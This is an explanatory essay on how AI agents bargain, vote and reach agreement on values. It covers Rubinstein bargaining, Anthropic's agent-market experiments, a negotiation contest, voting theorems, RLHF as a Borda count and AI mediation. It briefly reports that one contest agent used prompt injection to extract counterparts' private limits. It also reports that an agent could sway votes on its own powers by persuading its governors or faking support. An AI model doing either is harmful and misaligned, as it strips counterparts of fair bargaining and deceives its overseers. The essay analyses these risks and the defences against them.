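Nash's rule picks a price that seems fair but doesn't describe how the parties would reach it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a simple form of haggling. One side proposes a price, and the other accepts or makes a counteroffer in the next round. Each round of delay reduces the value of a deal, multiplying it by a discount factor of *δ*ₛ for the seller and *δ*ᵦ for the buyer.

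The seller, when proposing, has to leave the buyer just as much as the buyer would get by refusing and proposing next, and the same applies in reverse. If *x* is the seller's gain when the seller proposes and *y* is the buyer's gain when the buyer proposes, then

40 − *x* = *δ*ᵦ*y* and 40 − *y* = *δ*ₛ*x*

which gives

*x* = 40(1 − *δ*ᵦ)/(1 − *δ*ₛ*δ*ᵦ)

If both discount factors are 0.9 and the seller makes the first offer, the seller gains $21.05 and the price is $61.05. If the buyer is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, the price rises to $68.57. The less patient side gets a worse deal because the other side loses less by refusing an offer and waiting.

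The agent that makes the first offer has a small advantage here, which vanishes as the rounds get shorter. Two equally patient agents that exchange offers within seconds would settle almost exactly on Nash's $60. The principals' patience still affects the price, even when their agents reply quickly. If waiting costs the buyer 2% of the gain per day and the seller 1%, the seller gets two-thirds of the gain and the price is about $67. A buyer's agent should therefore keep its principal's deadline as private as the spending limit.

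Rubinstein's approach also shows when an outside offer affects the price. If the seller can leave at any time and take the $50 offer, the price stays at $60, because the buyer knows the seller would not give up $60 for $50. An outside offer of $70 would raise the price to $70 and no further. The $65 from Nash's formula applies when the talks may break down at any moment without either side choosing to end them, leaving the seller with the $50. When a seller mentions another offer, a capable buyer's agent would work out which situation it is in before agreeing to pay more.

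### When neither side knows the other's limit

In Rubinstein's game, both sides know each other's values, so the first offer is acceptable and they don't haggle. Real agents haggle partly to find out what the other side will accept, and some worthwhile sales fail as a result.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every sale that would benefit both buyer and seller. Their theorem assumes that each side knows only its own value for the item, that it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, that each side pursues its own interest and is free to stay out, and that nobody adds money from outside. A buyer will admit to a limit of $80 only if that pays at least as well as pretending it is $70, and a seller needs a similar reward for honesty. On average, these rewards add up to more than the two sides gain from trading. The theorem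 applies to agents of any intelligence.

A neutral intermediary can reduce the losses. Suppose both agents secretly send it their limits, and if the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's, the sale happens at the midpoint. If both agents were honest, the bicycle would sell for $60. But each can get a better price by exaggerating. When every value from $0 to $100 is equally likely on each side, the standard solution is for the $80 buyer to report $61.67 and the $40 seller to report $51.67, so the price is $56.67. The sale still happens, so exaggerating doesn't reduce the agents' combined gain. But if the seller's real limit were $60, the seller would report $65, and a sale worth $20 to the two agents together would fail. In general, under this solution, sales worth less than $25 don't happen.

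Under the same assumptions, here is how three possible rules compare:

| Intermediary's rule | Worthwhile sales that happen | Share of the possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint of the two reported limits | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50, which either side may refuse | 50% | 75% |
| Charge the buyer the seller's limit and pay the seller the buyer's limit | 100% | 100%, with a subsidy |

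Under the last rule, each agent does best by reporting honestly, because its report affects only whether the sale happens and not its own price. For the bicycle, though, the intermediary would collect $40 and pay out $80. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, in this case, no rule without a subsidy does better on average than the 84% that the midpoint rule achieves.

The intermediary can keep the limits out of the conversation, where a clever counterpart might extract them. After a sale, though, a seller who reported $51.67 and received $56.67 can calculate what the buyer reported. The intermediary also has to stop agents from trying one limit after another until a sale goes through.

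If developers trained both agents to report honestly, the agents would complete every worthwhile sale. But an honest buyer's agent that reported $80 to a seller's agent that exaggerated would pay $65.83, about $9 more than if it had also exaggerated. Honesty is therefore safe only if each side can verify that the other's agent is honest. Even then, a principal could give an honest agent a false limit.

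### Four markets with the same people

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which language models bargained with private limits and no intermediary. It ran four versions in parallel with the same people and goods, two with only Claude Opus 4.5 and two with a random mix of Opus and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The real market, which produced 186 deals, was one of the all-Opus versions, but participants learned this only after filling in a survey.

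Comparing the same people and items across markets gives these estimates of the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku:

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | No |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | No |

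Together, the two price effects imply that an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer would get about $5 more for an item than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer, which is a quarter of the mean price of $20.05. Anthropic points out that the agents chose whom to deal with, so the estimates could overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was better at finding good opportunities. The extra deals also matter because, unlike a better price, they needn't leave anyone else worse off.

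Even so, people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Baronchelli (2026), *Who governs the swarm?*, attributes this to people seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That would be true in an ordinary market, but Anthropic's survey showed people their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A difference of a few dollars on small items may be hard to notice. Averaging the ratings may also hide unfairness, because the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, and deals that were unfair in opposite directions would average out to the midpoint.

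Some participants had told Claude to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, aggressive instructions made no significant difference to sale prices or to the chance of a sale.

These results all come from volunteers at one AI company who traded small items with colleagues. People who distrusted agents, or had something valuable to lose, would probably not have volunteered.

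### An exchange of books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and swapped books on a trading floor. Clubic reports 201 participants.

Each person also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agents understood their principals. An agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But if the swaps were typical pairs, principals would have disagreed nearly 40% of the time when their agents swapped one book for another the agents ranked higher. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their principals, and much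 less because they traded badly.

Clubic reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help make sure everyone got a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. Yet on a score based on Claude's ranking of the books, ruthless agents gained only 0.02 over cooperative ones, while agents on Opus gained 0.12 over agents on Haiku. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions.

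How much that advantage benefits the people the agents represent is less certain, because the score is based on Claude's idea of their tastes. If that idea is wrong, a stronger agent may be better at getting books they don't want. Asking people to rank a few books before trading might help more than using a better model.

### Warm and dominant negotiators

Instructions mattered more in a contest where every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people from around the world to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Each agent negotiated with every other over the purchase of a chair, a lease and a job offer. Agents were judged on how much value they claimed for themselves, how much value the two sides created together, what impression they left and how quickly they reached a deal. The full contest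 included more than 180,000 negotiations.

In the chair sale, the agents could only divide a fixed gain. Agents negotiating a lease can also increase the total gain, because a lease has several issues on which they can trade concessions. Suppose moving in early is worth $200 to the tenant and costs the landlord $50, while a longer lease is worth $300 to the landlord and costs the tenant $100. If each concedes the issue they care less about, the tenant gains $100 and the landlord gains $250. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gains only half as much.

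Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Across about the first 120,000 negotiations, warm agents reached more deals, created more value in the lease and job negotiations, and left a better impression. When a deal was reached, warm agents gained less from it and dominant agents gained more. Warm agents could still gain more on average because they reached more deals. With invented figures, a warm agent that closes 90% of its deals and gains $18 on each averages $16.20 per negotiation, while a dominant one that closes 60% and gains $24 on each averages $14.40.

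MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* reports that warm agents consistently outperformed cold, ruthless ones. Participants chose their agents' styles themselves, so the warm agents' instructions may also have been better written in other ways. Warmth is a good general approach, but how much it helps depends on what happens if the talks fail. A seller with three other buyers waiting loses little if a negotiation fails, so it can be tough. A good impression also matters more when the parties will meet again and keep trust scores.

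These results don't really contradict Anthropic's, because the contest compared instructions that people had tested and refined, while the sellers in Anthropic's market had only mentioned their preferences in a short interview. Anthropic also acknowledges a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

The contest also rewarded tactics that wouldn't work on people. One of the most effective agents used prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal private information. Other agents did well by reasoning step by step before replying. The later version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* also mentions strategic concealment. Planning and concealing one's limit are ordinary parts of negotiating well, but prompt injection takes away the other side's ability to bargain. For example, a buyer's agent that learns the seller would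 accept as little as $40 can offer $41 and refuse to go higher.

Telling an agent to be suspicious is a weak defence, and Anthropic is reportedly still working out how wary its agents should be. A stronger defence is to keep the exact price limit in ordinary software that only approves or rejects a proposed price. The agent can't reveal a limit it doesn't know, but it also can't plan around it. The software still has to guard against repeated guesses at the limit.

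### Can a deal that both sides accept be unfair?

If the bicycle sells for $45, the seller gains $5 and the buyer gains $35. Both accepted the deal and are better off with it, which is a good reason not to cancel it. People with good lawyers or a talent for haggling have always got better terms, and few would call every such deal unfair.

But it matters why the price was $45. If the seller was in a hurry, the price reflects the seller's real situation. If the buyer's agent used prompt injection, the seller's agreement doesn't count for much. If the seller's agent ran on a weaker model, the case falls in between. Nobody deceived the seller, but the seller probably didn't know that a different agent would have got $60, and so never really agreed to that disadvantage.

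Small losses are a bigger concern when they recur over many deals. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated retail negotiations. Suppose a better agent costs $200 a year. It would be worth buying for someone whose agent spends $20,000 a year, who would save $400, but not for someone whose agent spends $5,000, who would save only $100. Poorer people would therefore keep paying higher prices. If sellers then upgraded too, the saving would disappear, but both sides would have to keep paying for better agents to avoid falling behind.

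Access to agents already depends partly on money. According to Clubic, OpenAI offers its personal agents only to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and Meta charges people who exceed a free allowance. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that agents could help people who never had the time or money for a negotiator, but could also widen inequalities in bargaining power if the best ones go first to the well-off. Both could happen at once. If agents dramatically cut the cost of searching and dealing, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect, even a person with a weak agent may do better than before while falling further behind a person with a strong one. People with no agent could do worst of all. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language models choosing between comparable goods tended to favour those described by a language model.

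The most direct remedy is for a market to give everyone the same model. That would remove the largest gap in Anthropic's experiments, but one company would then represent both sides and know each side's limit. Wealthier users might also move to a market that let them bring a better agent.

A market could instead replace haggling with fixed prices or sealed limits. In the earlier example, fixed prices gave up 25% of the possible gain and sealed limits gave up 16%. A 2% difference in price only moves money from one side to the other, whereas a failed sale destroys the gain for both. Haggling also makes some sales fail, so a market operator would need to measure how many before choosing. Fixed prices make most sense for ordinary goods with many sellers, where a buyer who finds the price too high can go elsewhere.

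Providers could also show people how well their agents did. One way is to replay a negotiation several times with a stronger model, much as Anthropic replayed its trading floors, and tell the user the usual difference in price. This takes computing power, and the replay needs a simulated counterpart that may not behave like the real one. Recent prices for similar items are easier to provide but are a poor guide for unusual items, such as a ten-year-old folding bicycle. The information should go only to the agent's own principal, because telling the other side which model it faces would help strong agents pick out weak ones.

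A right to cancel within a day would give people time to use that information. It would also leave the other side unsure of the sale, and some buyers would reserve several bicycles while looking for a better one. A cancellation fee equal to the other side's loss would discourage this, but would make it harder for someone with a bad deal to get out.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions to allocate shared resources, such as computing time, fairly. One model is the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone starts with the same budget. If each agent gets 100 points a week, a rich user can't outbid a poor one by spending more money. But a stronger agent would still get more for its 100 points, and equal budgets disadvantage someone who needs far more computing time than the others. The method also can't be used for the bicycle,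 since the seller wants dollars.

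## Combining conflicting values by vote or formula

Suppose a hospital wants AI agents to exchange patient records. Its patients care most about privacy, its doctors about speed and its managers about cost, and an agent represents each group. The agents can't simply bargain over these values as they would over a price.

### Values and prices

A price shows how much of one thing somebody will give up for another. The bicycle's seller would take any sum above $40, since the money makes up for losing the bicycle. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes values as standards that people use to make choices and that aren't merely a means to something else. Someone who keeps a friend's secret out of loyalty won't sell it for $500, and may find the offer insulting. When Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace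 deals in 2007, people who held the disputed issue sacred opposed a deal more strongly if it included money.

Even when people accept trade-offs, no common unit measures how much each of them cares. A patient who would pay $20 to keep a diagnosis private may care more than a richer manager who would pay $2,000. Some affected people, such as future patients, may also be absent. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that small children and animals need others to represent them.

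The hospital's groups can still reach a decision by voting, or by scoring the options and combining the scores with a formula.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

The hospital can buy the most private system (P), the speediest (S) or the cheapest (C):

| | First choice | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | P | S | C |
| Doctors | S | C | P |
| Managers | C | P | S |

Patients and managers prefer P to S, patients and doctors prefer S to C, and doctors and managers prefer C to P. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever system the hospital buys, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

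If the groups vote on two systems and then put the winner against the third, whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the outcome, because the system left out of the first vote always wins. C wins if the first vote is P against S, P wins if it is S against C, and S wins if it is C against P.

Other voting rules can break a cycle, but they don't all break it the same way. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. Each of these three rules picks a different winner:

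| Rule | How it works | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count | A first place earns 2 points and a second place 1 | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its voters' next choices count instead | A, which beats B by 12 to 11 after C drops out |
| Ranked pairs | If the majorities form a cycle, ignore the narrowest one | B, because A's one-vote majority over B doesn't count |

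### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings avoids all such problems. His theorem applies to rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and it sets four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
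- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- How the group ranks A against B depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Only a dictatorship, in which the group prefers A to B whenever one particular voter does, meets all four conditions. More capable agents can't avoid this, because the theorem holds even if every voter is honest. Designers have to give up one condition, and Conitzer and colleagues conclude that it should generally be the fourth.

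Designers can also drop the first condition if preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose the groups are deciding how many days to keep records, and each group likes an option less the further that option is from the group's ideal number. Majority preferences then can't form a cycle. Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to formulas that use comparable scores, since those scores measure how strongly each voter prefers A to B.

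### When a dishonest vote pays

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed separately in the 1970s that voters can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking of the options. Their theorem covers every rule that picks one winner from three or more options without using chance, provided that voters may have any ranking, every option can win and no single voter always decides the winner.

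In the hospital's vote, for example, if P faces S first and everyone votes honestly, the patients' last choice, C, wins. If the patients' agent instead votes for S in the first round, S beats P and then C, and the patients get their second choice.

The theorem doesn't establish how common such opportunities are or how hard they are to find. People may miss them, but an agent that knows the other ballots can find them by trying every possible ranking. With five options, there are only 120. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, created 600 small elections to test how well language models find these opportunities. They have published only baselines so far. In the elections where a false ballot could help, a random ballot helped 22% of the time.

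Keeping ballots secret does not protect every voting rule from manipulation. For *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks (not language models) to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters. The networks easily exploited the Borda count even when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. Instant runoff was much more resistant, although a voter with full information could still gain by manipulating it. When given only the winner of an honest vote, networks achieved 30–40% of the maximum gain under instant runoff but almost none under Minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Minimax is therefore a good choice for a small committee of agents, though it can't settle the hospital's vote, because each system loses to another by one vote.

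Agents may also vote honestly when lying would benefit them, though the evidence comes from other kinds of decision. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied procedures that match people to jobs or schools using the preferences they report. Language models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments. However, they weren't always more truthful under a procedure where lying never helps than under one where it sometimes does. This suggests that their honesty depends on more than incentives, and a principal could perhaps instruct them to lie. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that truthfulness varied between models even in auctions where honest bidding is always best. An honest agent may also pass on its principal's lie. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective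 Decision-Making* (2025) analyses how people strategically choose which preferences to reveal to the AI system that represents them.

Some rules for choosing a single number make lying useless. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate a chatbot's answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 they want, but the median stays at 6. This doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, because each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number. The hospital could safely use the median to decide how many days to keep records.

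### Sum, product or worst-off

Suppose the groups give up on voting and score three compromise plans instead. A score of 0 means that a plan is no better for the group than having no agreement:

| Plan | Doctors | Managers | Patients | Sum | Product | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X: all staff can see every record | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 100 | 1 |
| Y: only the treating doctors can see a record | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 | 196 | 4 |
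| Z: the patient must approve each use | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

The sum rule selects X because a point counts the same whoever gets it. The product rule, which extends Nash's solution for two-party trade, selects Y. Moving from X to Y multiplies the patients' score by 4 and each of the other two scores by 0.7, which multiplies the product by 4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 1.96. The worst-off rule, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, selects Z because it depends only on the lowest score.

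Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, point out that all three rules belong to one family. In its standard form, the group chooses the plan with the highest value of

Σ *u*¹⁻ᵅ / (1 − *α*)

where *u* is each party's score and *α* sets how much priority goes to parties with low scores. At *α* = 0 this is the sum rule. As *α* approaches 1 it becomes the product rule, and as *α* grows without limit it becomes the worst-off rule. With the hospital's scores, Y wins for every *α* from about 0.6 to 5, so the groups could agree on Y while disagreeing about how much inequality matters.

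If the patients' agent multiplies all its scores by ten, to 10, 40 and 50, the sums become 30, 54 and 60, and the sum rule switches to Z, the patients' favourite. The lowest scores become 10, 7 and 5, so the worst-off rule switches to X, the plan the patients like least. Every product becomes ten times larger, so the product rule still chooses Y. Of the three, only the product rule works when nobody knows whether a 5 from the patients means as much as a 5 from the doctors.

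The product rule doesn't prevent other kinds of exaggeration. If the patients' agent lowers only its score for Y, from 4 to 2, Y's product falls to 98 and Z wins.

Moore and colleagues asked people to choose the best compromise among three proposals for local health care. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another saved each group $51. The first has the larger sum of savings, and the second has the larger product. When the sum and product rules selected different proposals, people strongly preferred the product rule's choice. Language models' judgements differed from people's in important ways, so an agent shouldn't assume that its sense of a fair compromise matches its principal's.

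The $51 proposal is also the best one under the worst-off rule, so that scenario can't show that people think in terms of products. But Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the sum rule to the worst-off rule. The choice of formula matters less often than the hospital example suggests. The sum and product rules gave different results in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios when each group's benefit was 1, 51 or 101, and in about 17% of scenarios when the benefits were random numbers between 1 and 101.

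### What happens without an agreement

The scores measure gains over each group's BATNA, so a change in any group's BATNA can change which plan wins. Suppose the patients have a legal right to keep the present paper records, which they consider 3 points better than their original BATNA. Their gains fall to −2 for X, 1 for Y and 2 for Z, so they would refuse X, and Z beats Y by 50 to 49 under the product rule. If instead the doctors' and managers' BATNAs each improve by 5 points, the products are 25 for X, 16 for Y and 0 for Z, so X wins.

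A party can also gain leverage by making failed talks worse for someone else. Suppose the managers threaten to close a clinic if the talks fail, which would leave the patients 5 points worse off and affect nobody else. The patients' gains from a deal rise to 6, 9 and 10, and X, the managers' favourite plan, wins with a product of 600 to Y's 441. The threat wouldn't change the ranking under the sum rule, because it adds 5 to every plan's total. A group that uses the product rule should therefore measure gains from a fixed point that no party can worsen by making threats, such as everyone's existing legal rights.

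### Rights, vetoes and a moral parliament

Some values can act as fixed limits instead of entering the formula. If patients have a right to keep their records from staff who aren't treating them, the hospital must remove X before it compares the plans. Y then wins under the sum rule, by 18 to 15. The doctors and managers can't override this right by giving X higher scores, though a patient could waive it.

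A veto is broader, because its holder can block an option for any reason. If each group vetoed its last choice in the original vote, the patients would block C, the doctors P and the managers S, which would leave no options. Vetoes also favour whichever group minds least about failing to agree. They are best reserved for a few serious interests, and rights should be specific enough that some options always remain.

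A single agent can face a similar conflict if it is unsure which moral view is right. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed imagining a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to the probability the agent assigns to it. Delegates for the views then bargain and vote.

Suppose a hospital's agent has to set one policy for emergencies and another for medical research. It gives 60% of the seats to delegates who put saving lives first and 40% to delegates who put consent first. Getting their way on emergencies is worth 10 to the first group and 1 to the second, while getting their way on research is worth 1 to the first and 10 to the second. In a simple majority vote, the first group wins both decisions and the second gets nothing. In Bostrom's version, the delegates bargain as if a lottery weighted by seats will settle each issue. Without a deal, the first group expects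 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 and the second 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. If they trade votes so that the first group decides the emergency policy and the second decides the research policy, each gets 10.

Philosophers disagree about which formula best captures this idea. According to Moore and colleagues, Toby Newberry and Ord note that the product rule has many of the advantages of their parliamentary approach, while Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt prefer the sum because they consider the product too conservative. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a related design for AI systems, in which ethical principles act as voters and rank the possible answers.

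### The hidden vote in AI training

Developers already combine conflicting values when they train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose judgements to collect and how to combine them.

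Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the research since then. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer scores highly if people often prefer it to a random alternative, which favours inoffensive answers over ones that some people love and others hate. If developers first replace split judgements with the majority's choice, as many do, the method ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

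Because the standard method works like a Borda count, near-duplicate answers can change the result. Suppose three of five people prefer answer G to answer H, so G wins by 3 points to 2. If someone adds a paraphrase of H that everyone ranks just below H, there are three answers, and a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1. H then wins by 7 points to 6. An agent could therefore win a vote by submitting many versions of its favourite proposal. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

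A real reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when everyone agrees which is better. It scores every answer with the same limited set of parameters, so fitting other comparisons better may make it misrank that pair.

One simple comparison per person also doesn't provide enough information to apply the product rule. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sum rule ranks them equally, while the product rule ranks the first higher. With only one comparison per person, a population split between strong opposing preferences looks the same as one that doesn't care. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these populations apart.

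When majority preferences form a cycle, a system can choose by lottery. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other option or lottery would beat it by majority vote on average. In the hospital's original vote, each of the three systems would get a one-third chance. Lotteries are better suited to a chatbot that answers the same question many times than to a hospital that buys one system. When people almost always choose the answer they like better, the lottery's worst-case loss of total welfare is at most half the standard method's.

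The people who compare answers can misreport their preferences too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, and defines a weaker standard that allows a small gain.

### Who sets up the vote

A fair formula can still produce an unfair result if someone has rigged the list of voters, the options or the scale. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a way for people to govern AI agents by contributing money, acknowledges that its method assumes whose preferences count. It also warns that a capable agent could influence the vote on its own powers by persuading the people who govern it or faking public support.

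These problems have partial remedies. The hospital could choose patients at random to form a representative panel, as citizens' assemblies do, and give each person one vote however many agents they run. It could let anyone propose a plan and use a voting rule that isn't affected by near-duplicate plans. The product rule makes the scale matter less. These remedies don't settle who should make these choices, and a vote on the voting rule would need its own rule. But developers who train on human feedback without choosing a rule still end up with something like a Borda count, which is harder for people to challenge than an explicit rule.

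Majorities can also override the same minority every time. If 60 doctors and 40 patients disagree on ten issues and each side votes as a bloc, majority voting gives the doctors all ten. A lottery weighted by votes would give the patients four on average, but it might decide against them on the issue that matters most to them, so they would still need rights to protect them. Training can make the imbalance worse. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation concentrates a model's answers on a few favourites and amplifies majority views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups with very different values could have separate AI systems. This wouldn't work for a hospital that needs shared records, and the separate systems might come into conflict.

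Edelman and colleagues object that preferences don't show people's reasons. Two people who rank privacy first look the same in a vote even if one fears discrimination and the other is repeating a slogan. In a method they describe, a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when making difficult choices. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and an algorithm uses these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a test with a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is strong evidence that people can accept losing, though the interviews may have influenced the values participants reported.

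## Reaching agreement on values through argument and mediation

A vote or a formula takes each party's position as fixed, but positions can change if the hospital's agents also give reasons for them. Bonatti, Oliveira and colleagues (2013), in *On the integration of trust with negotiation, argumentation and semantics*, describe negotiations in which agents support their offers and refusals with arguments and may revise their preferences and even their goals.

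### Which arguments survive

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out which arguments in a dispute still stand. Write each argument down as a point, and draw an arrow from one to another if the first attacks the second. Then:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument that has no attackers left.
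4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose the managers' agent argues for a records system because it is cheap. The patients' agent replies that the supplier once leaked data, and the supplier shows that the leak happened at another company with a similar name. No other argument attacks the supplier's, so it is accepted. The patients' objection is therefore rejected, and the managers' argument is accepted again.

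The method reaches no decision when two arguments attack each other. Say an unconscious patient arrives at the hospital. The doctors' agent argues for opening the full record because treatment can't wait (Open). The patients' agent argues for keeping it closed because the patient hasn't consented to sharing it (Closed). Each argument has an attacker, so step 1 accepts neither.

In 2003 Trevor Bench-Capon added values to Dung's graphs. Each argument carries a label for the value it serves, and each audience has its own ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

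| | Doctors (speed above privacy) | Patients (privacy above speed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open attacks Closed | Succeeds | Fails |
| Closed attacks Open | Fails | Succeeds |
| Argument that stands | Open | Closed |

Each audience now has a clear answer, but the two answers have nothing in common. Suppose someone finds a form on which the patient agreed to emergency access. This provides a third argument, which attacks Closed. Bench-Capon treats facts as a value that every audience ranks first, so the attack succeeds for both. Closed is defeated and Open has no attackers left, so both audiences accept Open, and the patients' side does so without changing its values.

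Without the form, the two audiences can agree on anything neither has an argument against, such as logging every access and telling the patient afterwards, but they would still disagree about whether to open the record.

The result depends on who draws the graph. If a leak could put the patient in danger, Closed serves safety as well as privacy, and the doctors might rank it higher. An agent could also overwhelm the others with weak objections, since each objection counts until somebody answers it.

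### The Habermas Machine

A mediator can look for common ground without a graph. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested one built from language models. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works as follows:

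1. A group of about five people each write a short opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model turns the opinions into a set of candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule that doesn't let near-duplicates split the vote. In the experiments, people then ranked several statements themselves to choose a winner.
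5. Each person writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write new candidates, and the group again picks a winner.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator, with a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs in a comparison that left out the critique stage. Critiques improved the machine's statements. People preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time, and a control experiment showed that this wasn't just because it came later.

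Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the share of a group on one side of an issue from the share on the other. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Scores rose by about 8 points after mediation, but didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. Groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the convergence may be due to mediation in general rather than to the AI.

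Participants said their view had moved towards the group's in 30% of rounds and hadn't changed in 60%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from putting into words views that people already shared.

The minority made up 29% of a group on average. In an analysis of the texts, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, people's own views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

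### Critics and successors

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts a philosophical objection to the machine's goal. Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of deliberation. The original team had partly anticipated this objection by noting that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, which the team calls "settled disagreement".

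The method also has practical problems. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that it might produce short, bland statements in large groups. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would distort the simulated vote even if the voting rule is fair. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), certain groups are much less willing to accept AI mediation, and some people won't take part at all.

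For a thousand people, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then for clusters of ten tables, then for everyone. People could inspect the statements at every level, but a minority's views could be lost at the lowest one. If two people at each table object to a plan and no table's statement mentions their objections, the objections of 200 people never reach the next level. To prevent this, each table would have to pass on its objections along with its statement.

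*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) went further and let agents deliberate while their users were away. On its public platform, an agent interviews its user, joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion, and can propose group statements. All the agents in a discussion rank the proposals. By May 2026, 159 agents had taken part in 140 discussions.

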